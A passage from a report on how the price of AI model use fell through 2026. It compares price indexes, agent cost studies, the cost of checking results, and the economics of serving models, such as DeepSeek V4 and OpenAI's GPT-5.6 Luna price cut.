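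*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the scientific software company CatalystNeuro, gives an even higher figure. It estimates that the price of a given level of ability fell 30-fold in a year, based on Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task. A company blog is a weaker source than the studies above, but a 30-fold fall in a single good year is compatible with a 13-fold average.

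### Price indexes for the whole market

Statisticians who measure inflation have long dealt with products that improve while their prices stay put, such as computers. One of their tools is the matched-model index, which compares each product's price with its own price a week or a month earlier. It misses any improvement that arrives with a new product, because a new product has no earlier price. A hedonic index estimates how much extra sellers charge for quality and takes that out:

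log(price) = α + β × capability + δ(date)

β is the difference in log price that goes with one more unit of capability. δ follows the price of a model whose capability stays constant.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, built both kinds of index from models sold on OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026. They combined scores from many tests into one measure of capability and also held constant each model's speed, the length of text it can handle, whether it reasons before answering and whether its weights are open. In this index, which gives more weight to more heavily used models, prices fell 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold, halving in less than seven months.

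The matched-model index fell 14% a year. When Zhang and colleagues weighted it by tokens, it rose about 11% a year, because Google and DeepSeek raised the promotional launch prices of two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. A third index, the average price buyers paid per token, fell 17% a year. If the price of constant capability fell 71% while the average price paid per token fell 17%, buyers took most of the gain as better models rather than lower prices.

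Zhang and colleagues conclude that prices fall because new models arrive, and that versions already on sale seldom get cheaper. The posted price of a closed-weight model changes in 4.8% of the months it is on sale. At that rate, a version's price would change once every 21 months, but developers typically sell a version for only 16 months. Prices change more often when open-weight models are included, in 3.5% of weeks, or about once every 29 weeks. When the price of an important version changes, it goes up as often as down.

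The price cuts of 2026 mostly fit this account, since nearly all of them came with a new version. The main exception is OpenAI's July cut to GPT-5.6 Luna. One large cut doesn't overturn a pattern that covers almost three years, but it shows that a seller can reprice an existing model very quickly.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. The study covers 21,024 posted prices and gives every listing about the same weight, however much people use it. From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token fell by 40% a year (0.51 in logs), or a factor of 1.7. The average posted price rose by 7% a year, so the whole fall comes from the rising capability of the models on sale, which improved by about one and a half standard deviations in 18 months.

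A hedonic index values an improvement in capability at the extra price the market charges for it. In Zhu's main estimate, a model that is one standard deviation more capable typically has a price about 75% higher. If sellers charge little extra for a better model, the index counts even a big improvement as a modest price cut. Tracking the cheapest model that reaches a given score, by contrast, counts the full price drop when a very cheap model reaches a score that only a flagship could reach before.

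Zhu's figure also depends on which tests are used to build the capability scale. Ten tests connect older models with newer ones, and six of the nine that Zhu could check behave differently for models released in different years, possibly because developers trained on them. Removing those six hardly changes the ranking of models, but it changes the distances between them on the scale, which the index depends on. Across Zhu's six combinations of tests and methods, the estimated yearly fall in price ranges from 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold, and for two of them the 95% interval includes no fall.

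Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu's main period ends in July, just as OpenAI cut its prices and two months before GPT-6 Luna, so the estimate excludes those low prices. Adding August 2026 raised the yearly rate of decline to 0.73 in logs, or 2.1-fold. But the August prices came from a different source with a largely different set of listings, and most models on sale in both July and August did not change price.

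Estimates from Zhu's data disagree on whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task rose or fell, so the data do not establish a decline. The estimates rest on token counts that Artificial Analysis measured once, in the summer of 2026, and they include only 14 of the 87 models that made up Epoch AI's cheapest routes. Zhu acknowledges that this is too little to test the 13-fold figure.

### Why the estimates disagree

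The table converts each estimate to the factor by which the price fell. A fall of 71% leaves 29% of the price, so the factor is 1 / 0.29, or about 3.4. A yearly fall of 0.51 in the log of the price is a factor of e^0.51, or about 1.7. The OECD figure comes from an index that Zhu cites. The index fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, and it also covers models for images and other media.

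| Estimate | Period | What it prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | 2021–2024 | Tokens, cheapest model | 10-fold (90%) |
| Epoch AI, 2025 study | To February 2025 | Tokens, cheapest model | 9- to 900-fold (89–99.9%) |
| Erol and colleagues | To early 2025 | A correct answer | 3.23- and 24.5-fold (69% and 96%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, best value | April 2024–November 2025 | Whole test | 4.7- to 11.7-fold (79–91%) |
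| Gundlach and colleagues, all models | April 2024–November 2025 | Whole test | 1.6- to 7.0-fold (38–86%) |
| Roodman | 2023–2026 | Test performance, cheapest route | 13-fold (92%) |
| CatalystNeuro | Year to August 2026 | Task | 30-fold (97%) |
| OECD | March 2023–January 2025 | Quality-adjusted index | 2.4-fold (59%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, quality-adjusted | February 2024–October 2026 | Tokens, weighted by use | 3.4-fold (71%) |
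| Zhu, quality-adjusted | January 2025–July 2026 | Tokens, no weighting by use | 1.7-fold (40%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, same versions | February 2024–October 2026 | Tokens, unweighted | 1.2-fold (14%) |
| Zhu, same versions | January 2025–July 2026 | Tokens, unweighted | 1.1-fold (7%) |

Estimates based on the price per token, rather than the cost of a whole test, can be too high or too low. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold but the cost only about threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled. An estimate based only on token prices would have shown the cost rising.

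In 2024 and early 2025, the effect often went the other way because the first reasoning models produced far more output than their predecessors. Gundlach and colleagues cite this as one reason their estimated rates of decline are lower than those in Epoch AI's 2025 study. Their data also start in April 2024, so they miss the large early declines, and include almost ten times as many models per test.

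Including all models instead of only the best value also lowers the estimates of Gundlach and colleagues by between a quarter and two thirds. The choice of models can't explain all of the difference between estimates, because Zhu also followed the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability and found that its price per token fell only 1.6-fold a year for the middle of the January 2025 range and 2.3-fold for the top quarter. Much of the difference between these rates and 13-fold must come from counting tokens used as well as token prices, and from the tests and scores chosen.

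Weighting by use probably explains part of the difference between Zhu's estimate and that of Zhang and colleagues. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu's quality-adjusted price fell 7-fold a year unweighted and 21-fold weighted by use. Buyers on OpenRouter can switch easily, and they seem to have concentrated their use where prices fell fastest. The two studies also cover different months, and only Zhang and colleagues include the releases of September 2026.

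The estimates of 5-fold to 13-fold are the most relevant for a builder who can change models freely and whose task resembles a science or mathematics test, because they follow the best offer and count the tokens it uses. A firm that stays with one version should expect almost no price decline. For coding agents, the best available estimate is 4.7-fold, from SWE-bench Verified, but its interval is too wide to use for planning. None of the market indexes accounts for the price of cached input in the way an agent uses it. Zhu, for example, assumes three input tokens for every output token, whereas the 40-call run in the first section reads 98 input tokens for every output token.

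### The newest models cost more to run

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each of their three tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Their data include only five to seven record holders per test, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the cost rose on all three.

The cost of reaching a record score can rise even while the price of a fixed score falls quickly. Suppose the price of computation falls tenfold, but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much computation. The new record then costs ten times what the old one did, although matching the old one now costs only a tenth as much as before. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the progress among best-value models coincided with higher spending. On the software and mathematics tests, less than a fifth did.

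The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this burden will last. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he compares reinforcement learning, in which a developer lets a model attempt many tasks and reinforces what works, with inference, the computation a model does each time someone uses it. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model. The model's score on AIME problems rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Matching the larger gain through training alone would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

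A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, whereas inference costs money on every use. Ord expects further increases in reinforcement learning on that scale to become impractical soon. Most later gains from this approach would then have to come from longer reasoning, which would make each use cost more.

In a second essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord looks for signs of this in the cost of agents. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Ord divides the cost of a task by its length in human working time to get an hourly rate comparable with a wage. Using a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, he finds the task length at which each model is cheapest per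 hour. These lowest rates range from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer.

Longer tasks cost much more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks of 45 minutes and $120 an hour on tasks of two hours. On tasks of around an hour and a half, the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour and still failed half the time. Across the models on the chart, those with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concludes that agents will become affordable for long tasks some time after they are first able to do them, and that this delay may grow.

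Ord calls the evidence moderate, which seems about right. The chart has few models, and METR's prices for the OpenAI models were only estimates, which Ord suspects were several times too high. METR also lets a model run until it stops improving, so the total spent doesn't show the minimum cost of a result. All the models on the chart are more than a year old.

In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepts that the first use of a new ability can be expensive but doubts that it stays expensive. It estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. If copying the web interface of a complex economic model first costs $50,000, at the faster rate it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Ord's data can't show this later decline because his comparison includes only models that were the best available when they were released.

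According to the reply, OpenAI's training charts have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis. Newer reinforcement learning methods may also achieve more with the same amount of computation. In a much smaller-scale study that Epoch AI cites, one of two methods improved more than twice as fast as the other.

Epoch AI also lists reasons for caution about its own position. A capable general agent may need a minimum model size, which would slow the decline. Small models that imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than in other work. The reply also rejects Epoch AI's 2025 estimates as poor evidence because they don't account for output length and are especially vulnerable to models being trained on the test.

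Ord and Epoch AI are mostly answering different questions, and both can be right. Buyers who always want the newest capability keep paying more, while others wait for its price to fall. The length of the wait depends on which of the estimates above applies. If a new capability costs ten times what a buyer can afford, the wait is one year if prices fall 10-fold a year, 17 months at 5-fold, almost two years at the 3.4-fold estimated by Zhang and colleagues, and four and a half years at Zhu's 1.7-fold. There is no reliable estimate of the rate for long software tasks, the subject of Ord's second essay.

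### GPT-5.6 Luna against GPT-5.5

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, which had been the company's flagship eleven weeks earlier. Luna launched at one fifth of GPT-5.5's prices, and the July cut brought it down to one twenty-fifth.

OpenAI's launch table has results for both models on 23 tests. Luna scores higher on 9 and lower on 14. On agentic and professional work it scores higher on 7 of 10 tests, including Agents' Last Exam and SWE-bench Pro, a harder test related to SWE-bench Verified. It scores higher on only 2 of the other 13, and does worse on academic science questions, hard mathematics and images. This grouping is Kaliaperumal's own, and it slightly favors Luna because it counts GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over long texts, as agentic or professional work.

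The largest gap between Luna and GPT-5.5 is in memory for long inputs. On MRCR, which tests whether a model can find the right passage in a long text, Luna scores 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scores 81.5%. This is a serious weakness for an agent on a long run, and tests with shorter tasks would not reveal it.

Luna compares better with older models. Kaliaperumal calculates a score of 92.9% for it on SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 in August 2025. Luna's score comes from an independent tester rather than OpenAI, so part of the 18-point difference may reflect how each ran the test.

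The comparison with GPT-5.5 is a poor basis for a yearly rate. A fivefold fall in eleven weeks, continued at the same pace, would be about 2,000-fold in a year, and it would apply only to the minority of tests on which Luna matches the older model. The comparison also covers only token prices, not how many tokens and attempts each model needs.

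## Controlled measurements of what a coding task costs

The 40-call run in the first section uses assumed token counts. To measure real ones, researchers give agents fixed tasks, run each task several times and record the bill. They have found that two runs of the same task with the same model often differ in cost by a factor of two, and that the wording of the request and the choice of harness also affect the cost. A low bill is worth little if the result is wrong, so the comparison should also include the cost of checking the work.

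### What eight models spent on 500 tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, four times each. All 16,000 runs used the open-source harness OpenHands. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.

The average task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a coding puzzle answered in one reply. Most of the difference was input, because the harness resends the whole history at each step. Bai and colleagues found that cached input was Claude Sonnet 4.5's largest expense at every stage of the work, even at the discounted rate. In one run they traced, the cost of cached input rose slowly and steadily, while sudden jumps in cost came when the agent opened a file, ran tests or wrote a script, all of which add new text.

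Some models needed far more tokens than others for the same work. Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. Task difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because the models ranked in much the same order on the 230 tasks that all of them solved. Less efficient models tended to view and edit the same files repeatedly. On the 100 tasks that no model solved, Kimi K2 used about two million more tokens per task than on the 230 that every model solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more. Agents seem unable to tell reliably when to give up on a task.

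The token counts are more reliable than the dollar figures for GPT-5. Bai and colleagues quote a price of $0.125 per million cached tokens, which is a tenth of the input price, but their cost formula uses a fifth of the input price, which would overstate the bill.

Neither people nor models were good at predicting which tasks would be expensive. SWE-bench Verified includes programmers' estimates of how long each task would take a professional, but these were only weakly related to token use (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order). About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The models also inspected the code and forecast their own token use before starting. The correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and the forecasts were usually too low. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4,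 the forecast cost more than twice as much as the task itself.

### Why longer runs do not succeed more often

Bai and colleagues also ranked the four runs of each task by cost. The success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off. In the most expensive runs, the agent viewed and edited the same files repeatedly much more often, which suggests that it was repeating work without making progress.

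A rising bill is therefore a poor sign of progress, but the comparison doesn't show that a bigger budget is useless. The length of a run partly depends on how well it is going, because an agent stops early if it finds the bug quickly and keeps spending if it doesn't. Testing whether extra spending helps would require setting the budget or effort level in advance and comparing success rates. Across models, those that used more tokens generally did solve more tasks, although Kimi K2 used the most and solved the fewest.

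### How the wording of a request changes the bill

In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) measured how much a bug's description affects the cost of having a model work on it, using Moonshot's Kimi K3 and five tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task had twelve descriptions. The fullest had eight parts, including a user story (a short account of what the user needs), example cases with expected results, and a list of requirements. Most of the others left out one or more parts. Smékal ran every description 15 times at each of three effort settings, for a total of 2,700 runs.

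Cutting the full description down to the user story raised the average cost by 29.7%. Costs rose on all five tasks, by 13% to 24% on four and by 115% on the fifth. Without the fifth task, the average increase would be about 18%. The 90% interval runs from 5.1% to 58.7%, and the 95% interval just includes zero. The rise on every task is fairly good evidence that the shorter description increases costs, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

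A longer task description doesn't always save money. Leaving out the requirements, edge cases or success criteria had no clear effect, but leaving out the example cases increased the number of steps by 7%. At low effort, pasting in the raw output of the failing test was cheapest on four of the five tasks, not counting a description that gave the agent the fix. Smékal infers that agents benefit most from being told exactly which cases must pass.

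The effort setting affected cost more than the wording did. An average run cost $0.12 at low effort and $0.56 at maximum effort. But the success rate was at least 98% on four of the five tasks, so the study can't show whether more effort or a fuller description would be worth the extra cost on harder work.

Repeated runs with the same description and effort typically varied by a factor of 1.34 around their average. With that spread, the most expensive of four runs will usually cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest. This is close to the twofold difference that Bai and colleagues found on average between the cheapest and most expensive of their four runs. They also report differences of up to 30-fold in tokens on the same task, but that is an extreme, and a roughly twofold difference is more realistic for budgeting.

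Smékal also tried to predict the cost of a new task. Data from four other tasks showed how cost varied with the description and effort setting, and a single 11-cent trial run of the new task set its overall level. The median error was 36%, compared with 161% without the trial run. A builder would have to budget 1.9 times the predicted amount to cover nine settings in ten. Ten trial runs reduced the median error only to 25%.

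The method is of limited use for a one-off job, because the trial run is a complete attempt and most attempts at these tasks succeeded. It should help more when a builder repeats work many times under different settings.

### Tracing two results about harnesses

A builder can also try to save money by changing the harness. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026), a November case study of 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains, cites two relevant results. In one, removing 38.4% of the text returned by tools raised the bill by 6.8%. In the other, the cost of a finished feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses. The original sources report both figures, but with important qualifications.

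#### Trimming tool output

Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, ran Claude Code on 103 tasks with and without tools that shorten the text an agent reads. They used three Claude models and recorded the actual charges for 2,908 runs. An experimental version of RTK, an open-source program that compresses the output of commands, increased the cost by 6.8% (95% interval 2.8% to 11.3%) and hardly changed the success rate.

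Tool output accounted for only about 3.3% of the cost of these runs, so removing 38.4% of it could save at most 1.3%. The agent also took 5% more steps on average, and it rereads the whole prompt at every step. Weinberger and Hozez suggest that the agent may have been searching for material that the compression had removed, whereas Agarwal and colleagues state this as the cause.

Tool output made up a small share of the cost partly because the runs were short, averaging four or five steps. About three quarters of the cost came from the harness's standing instructions and tool definitions. In the 40-call run, tool results make up about 40% of the bill on GPT-6.1 Sol. Removing 38.4% of them would cut the bill by about 16% if the agent took no extra steps. Weinberger and Hozez also tested longer sessions, in which an earlier version of the compressor raised costs by 6.5%, but these covered only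 three tasks.

Among the other tools, Headroom, which rewrites requests on their way to the model, raised the bill by 48.4%. The standard version of RTK lowered it by 2.7% but removed hardly any text. On the tasks that Weinberger and Hozez held back for confirmation, RTK's saving could have been due to chance.

The table compares the cost shares in these runs with Smékal's and those in the 40-call example. Fresh input includes text that the seller bills as cache writes.

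| Runs | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weinberger and Hozez, Claude models | 46% | 35% | 10% | 9% |
| Smékal, Kimi K3 | 13% | 36% | 51% | none |
| 40-call example, GPT-6.1 Sol | 31% | 33% | 36% | none |

Cached input accounts for about a third of the bill in all three, but the other shares vary widely. A builder who spends half the money on output, as Smékal did, can save only a little by shortening the input.

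In a smaller experiment by Weinberger and Hozez, compressing the context made each attempt cheaper but each solved task more expensive. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 one attempt at each of 29 programming tasks. Compression cut the cost per attempt by 17%, but the model solved two tasks instead of five, so the cost per solved task roughly doubled. With so few solved tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

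Reducing the number of steps seems more promising than trimming text. In Smékal's runs, cost correlated strongly with the number of steps. *FlowPlan* (2026) compared methods and found that cutting out repeated agent interactions saved more than shortening the context when the shortening itself took a lot of computation. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for costs that recur when an agent works on the same project day after day. Its external controller reduced the average token cost by 18.4–30.9% across Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, with similar success rates.

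#### The cost of a merged feature

The 2.5-fold figure comes from a consulting company's engineering blog. In *Token Price Is the Wrong Number*, velimattiv (2026) asked agents to build a real login feature and counted the feature as merged once an automated reviewer running on Claude Opus 4.8 approved it. With the same style of self-review before submission, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the task cost $11.99 in Claude Code, $11.74 in GitHub Copilot and $29.38 in OpenCode, an open-source harness.

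The OpenCode figure comes from a single run by an author with little experience of that harness. In the other two harnesses, Sonnet 4.6 cost between $11.74 and $16.83 across all the self-review styles, only a 1.4-fold difference. Default settings also explain part of the variation. The newer Sonnet 5 cost about $23 in Claude Code and $12 in Copilot, but in a single run, lowering Claude Code's effort setting cut the cost of its main coding phase from about $10 to $5.24.

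velimattiv's separate figures for coding and review are more useful than the 2.5-fold headline. MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small model available only through Copilot, did the coding for 5 cents in one run and 8 cents in another. Its work needed two and four rounds of review, which cost $8.27 and $16.95. A cheap model can therefore produce an expensive feature, but it doesn't have to. The two cheapest merged features in the whole experiment, at $5.56 and $6.96, came from another small model, GPT-5.4 mini.

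### CAISI's comparisons of DeepSeek and American models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, has twice compared the cost of using DeepSeek's models and American ones, with opposite results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance on 13 tests. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the US model as GPT-5 mini.

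Seven months later, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. Depending on the test, it cost from 53% less to 41% more.

CAISI used these prices per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | 40-call run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 | $0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 | $0.30 |

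V4 Pro cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for uncached input but less than a fifth as much for cached input. With equal token use, V4 Pro would have been 16% cheaper on the 40-call agent run. Results on individual tests differ from that figure because the models used different numbers of tokens and the tests need different mixes of input and output.

The choice of GPT-5.4 mini affects the result. CAISI excluded US models that did significantly worse on public tests or cost significantly more per token, which left only this one. The price filter excludes any model that makes up for expensive tokens by using fewer of them, because CAISI applied it before measuring what tasks cost.

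CAISI also counted costs only on tasks that both models solved. This prevents a model from looking cheap because it stops early on hard tasks, but it also excludes the cost of failed attempts. Each model solved about 32% of the hard cybersecurity challenges in CAISI's test, so the cost comparison leaves out at least two thirds of them.

Counting the cost of failures can change which model is cheaper. Suppose two models each solve a third of the tasks and spend 10 cents on each success, but on each failure the first spends 10 cents and the second keeps trying until it has spent 50. CAISI's method would rate them as equally expensive, but the cost-of-pass would be $0.30 for the first and $1.10 for the second. Bai and colleagues found a gap in Kimi K2's token use between solved and unsolved tasks, which suggests that such differences are real, although CAISI limited them by capping the tokens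 an agent could use.

The method also doesn't measure the value of tasks that only a stronger model can do. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the same cybersecurity challenges, more than twice as many as either cheap model. The relative cost of the tasks that both cheap models can solve is irrelevant to a buyer who needs those extra solutions.

### Adding the cost of checking

Cost-of-pass treats telling a good result from a bad one as free. In practice a person or a program has to check every attempt, including the failures:

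cost per success = (task cost + checking cost) / success rate

A model that succeeds half the time needs an average of two attempts per success, and therefore two checks, while one that succeeds 80% of the time needs 1.25 of each. The more each check costs, the stronger the case for using the model that needs fewer checks.

The 40-call run costs $0.04 on GPT-6 Luna and $2.35 on Claude Fable 5.1. The table uses assumed success rates of 50% for Luna and 80% for Fable, for illustration only.

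| Cost of one check | Luna, per success | Fable, per success |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0.08 | $2.94 |
| $0.01 (automatic test) | $0.10 | $2.95 |
| $3.81 | $7.70 | $7.70 |
| $5 (brief human check) | $10.08 | $9.19 |
| $20 (longer human check) | $40.08 | $27.94 |

Luna is about 30 times cheaper than Fable per success when results are checked with a one-cent test. Fable becomes cheaper per success when a check costs more than $3.81, as a $5 human check does, even though its cost per task is almost 60 times as high.

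At the $120 an hour that Ord uses for a software engineer, $5 pays for two and a half minutes of the engineer's time, and ten minutes cost $20. AI review isn't necessarily cheap either. In velimattiv's experiment, features that passed at the first attempt cost between $2.89 and $4.96 to review, which is close to the break-even point.

A builder can also try Luna first and use Fable only if the result fails the check. If Fable still succeeds 80% of the time on the tasks Luna failed, this approach costs about $1.50 per success with the one-cent test, roughly half as much as using Fable alone. With the $5 check, it costs $9.63 per success, slightly more than Fable alone, because the builder pays to check so many of Luna's failed attempts.

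The formula treats attempts as independent, each with the same chance of success, which is often wrong. In the study by Bai and colleagues, all eight models solved the same 230 of the 500 tasks, and no model solved any of another 100, so failures concentrate on particular tasks. A 50% success rate may mean that a model nearly always solves half the tasks and almost never solves the rest. Retrying the difficult half would then raise the cost and rarely produce a solution.

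It also assumes that the check is never wrong. If an automatic test accepts a fifth of wrong results, one in six of Luna's accepted results is wrong, compared with one in 21 of Fable's. The cheap model's advantage therefore depends on the test being both reliable and cheap.

velimattiv found that AI review can miss a lot. On a second feature, the Opus reviewer approved versions by Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet that passed 30, 18 and 16 of the team's 38 unit tests, which check whether the code behaves correctly. Across about 30 runs, the rounds of review and correction hardly changed the test scores. Planning before the coding began helped more, at least for Sonnet 5. It usually passed about 12 tests on its own, though its scores ranged from 11 to 33. With a plan written by Opus, it passed 27 to 29 in each of four runs, for a few dollars more per run.

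## What it costs to serve a model

The cost of running a model determines how far a seller can cut prices before it loses money. OpenAI attributed its largest price cut, 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna, to efficiency, but the gains it quantified total only about 30%. Much of the rest of the cut was probably possible because the launch price was high.

### The cost of a chip-hour

Models run on specialized chips, mostly GPUs, which companies own or rent by the hour. Dividing the rent by the number of tokens the chip produces gives the basic cost:

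cost per million tokens = hourly rent × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600)

A chip that rents for $3 an hour and produces 5,000 tokens a second makes 18 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about $0.17. If the chip is idle half the time, the cost doubles to about $0.33.

The $3 hourly rate is realistic for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. In *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, Narahari (2026) puts most rates for a single chip between $2 and $7 an hour and cites a market median of $3.39. The article appears on the site of a company that rents out H100s for $2.73 an hour.

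The figure of 5,000 tokens a second depends much more on the model and how the seller runs it. In early 2025, DeepSeek published figures from one day of serving its V3 and R1 models on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. On average, a chip wrote about 1,850 tokens a second or read about 9,200, including cached ones. At $3 an hour per chip, that is $0.45 per million tokens written and $0.09 per million read.

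### Reading, writing and sharing a chip

Reading a prompt is cheaper than writing a response because the whole prompt is available from the start, so the model can process its tokens together. Reading also produces the key-value cache (KV cache), which stores intermediate results for each token that the model reuses later. The model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and the KV cache from memory. Moving this data takes longer than the arithmetic, so much of the chip's computing power goes unused.

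Sellers recover that power by batching, which means generating the next token for many users in the same pass. The chip then fetches the parameters once for the whole group. If 100 users share a chip and each gets 50 tokens a second, the chip produces 5,000 tokens a second. Serving a lone user at the same speed would cost almost $17 per million tokens, 100 times the batched cost. In practice, a lone user's replies would come faster, but nowhere near 100 times faster.

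Batch size is limited because every user's KV cache takes up memory and large batches slow everyone down. This probably explains part of the premium for speed. OpenAI's Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. Customers who can wait pay less, as with Google's half-price batch rate, because the seller can run their work whenever chips are free.

### How DeepSeek V4 gets more from each chip

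DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes several ways to reduce the work per token, including a mixture-of-experts design. This design divides much of the model into many small parts, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Each layer of V4 Flash has 256 experts and uses six of them for each token, plus one that every token uses. The model therefore uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters per token, compared with 37 billion for V3 and R1. If speed rose in proportion, the 1,850 tokens a second would become about 5,300, close to the figure in the basic sum.

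A mixture of experts saves computation but not memory. V4 Pro uses only 3% of its parameters for each token, but all 1.6 trillion have to be in memory. Even at half a byte each, they fill 800 gigabytes, the entire memory of ten H100s. The design also needs many simultaneous users to run efficiently. When V4 Flash writes the next token for 256 users, each expert handles only six of them on average. A small host or someone with a single machine can't spread the work of fetching experts over as many users as a large seller can.

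V4 stores most of its experts' parameters at lower precision, using four bits each instead of the more usual eight or sixteen. This reduces the memory they need and the data the chip has to move. It doesn't yet speed up the arithmetic, because current chips multiply a four-bit number by an eight-bit number no faster than they multiply two eight-bit numbers. DeepSeek estimates that future chips could do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

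V4 saves the most on long texts. In an ordinary design, the model compares each new token with every earlier one. V4 merges groups of tokens into single entries, four at a time in some layers and 128 at a time in others. In the layers that merge four, V4 Flash then uses only the 512 most relevant entries. The table compares the models on texts of one million tokens, using DeepSeek's own estimates.

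| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Computation per token | Size of KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 27% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 10% | 7% |

The savings are smaller for shorter texts, where looking back is a smaller part of the work.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the next version must keep 890 bytes of KV cache per token in the chip's fast memory, a quarter of what V4 Flash needs. At the end of the 40-call run, the 88,000-token prompt would need 78 megabytes. DeepSeek's first model used 437 times as much per token, so the same prompt would have needed 34 gigabytes for one user, more than two fifths of an H100's memory.

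DeepSeek also saves the cache to disk between requests, which lets it charge the cached rate for repeated text. V4 keeps a detailed record of the last 128 tokens in every layer, and storing all of these records takes about eight times as much space as the compressed entries, so the saved cache isn't always complete. If DeepSeek stores none of the records, V4 Flash has to reprocess up to 5,504 tokens each time it resumes, compared with the 2,000 new tokens in each step of the 40-call run. V4.1 Flash reprocesses only the most recent window of tokens, which gives an approximate result, but DeepSeek found almost no loss in quality.

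V4.1 Flash also needs less compute to read new text. Most of a prompt passes through only the first half of the model's layers, so the model uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing. This suits agents, which read far more than they write.

Speculative decoding speeds up writing. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping them up to the first one it rejects. If the draft has k tokens and the large model accepts each with probability a, the average number of tokens per pass is:

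(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With five drafted tokens and an 80% acceptance rate, each pass yields 3.7 tokens instead of one. At 50%, it yields about two. Checking uses computing power that could serve other users, so V4.1 Flash estimates how likely each drafted token is to be accepted and adjusts how many it checks based on how busy the system is.

Lower serving costs don't always lead to lower prices for customers. V4.1 Flash was only slightly cheaper than V4 Flash after the August price rise. Part of the reason may be that V4.1 Flash has almost twice as many parameters and uses slightly more of them to generate text.

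### Does efficiency explain the Luna cut?

The day before it cut Luna's price, OpenAI published *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), an engineering post about the savings. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, rewrote kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on the chip. Together with other kernel work, this lowered serving costs by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments to improve its own draft model, which made generating tokens more than 15% more efficient. *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, presents these two results as the savings the company was passing on.

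The two gains multiply:

0.80 × (1 / 1.15) ≈ 0.70

Costs would therefore fall by about 30%, enough to justify cutting Luna's input price from $1 to $0.70. OpenAI cut it to $0.20. Reaching that price through efficiency alone would require each chip to do about 3.5 times as much work, cutting the remaining cost by another 71%.

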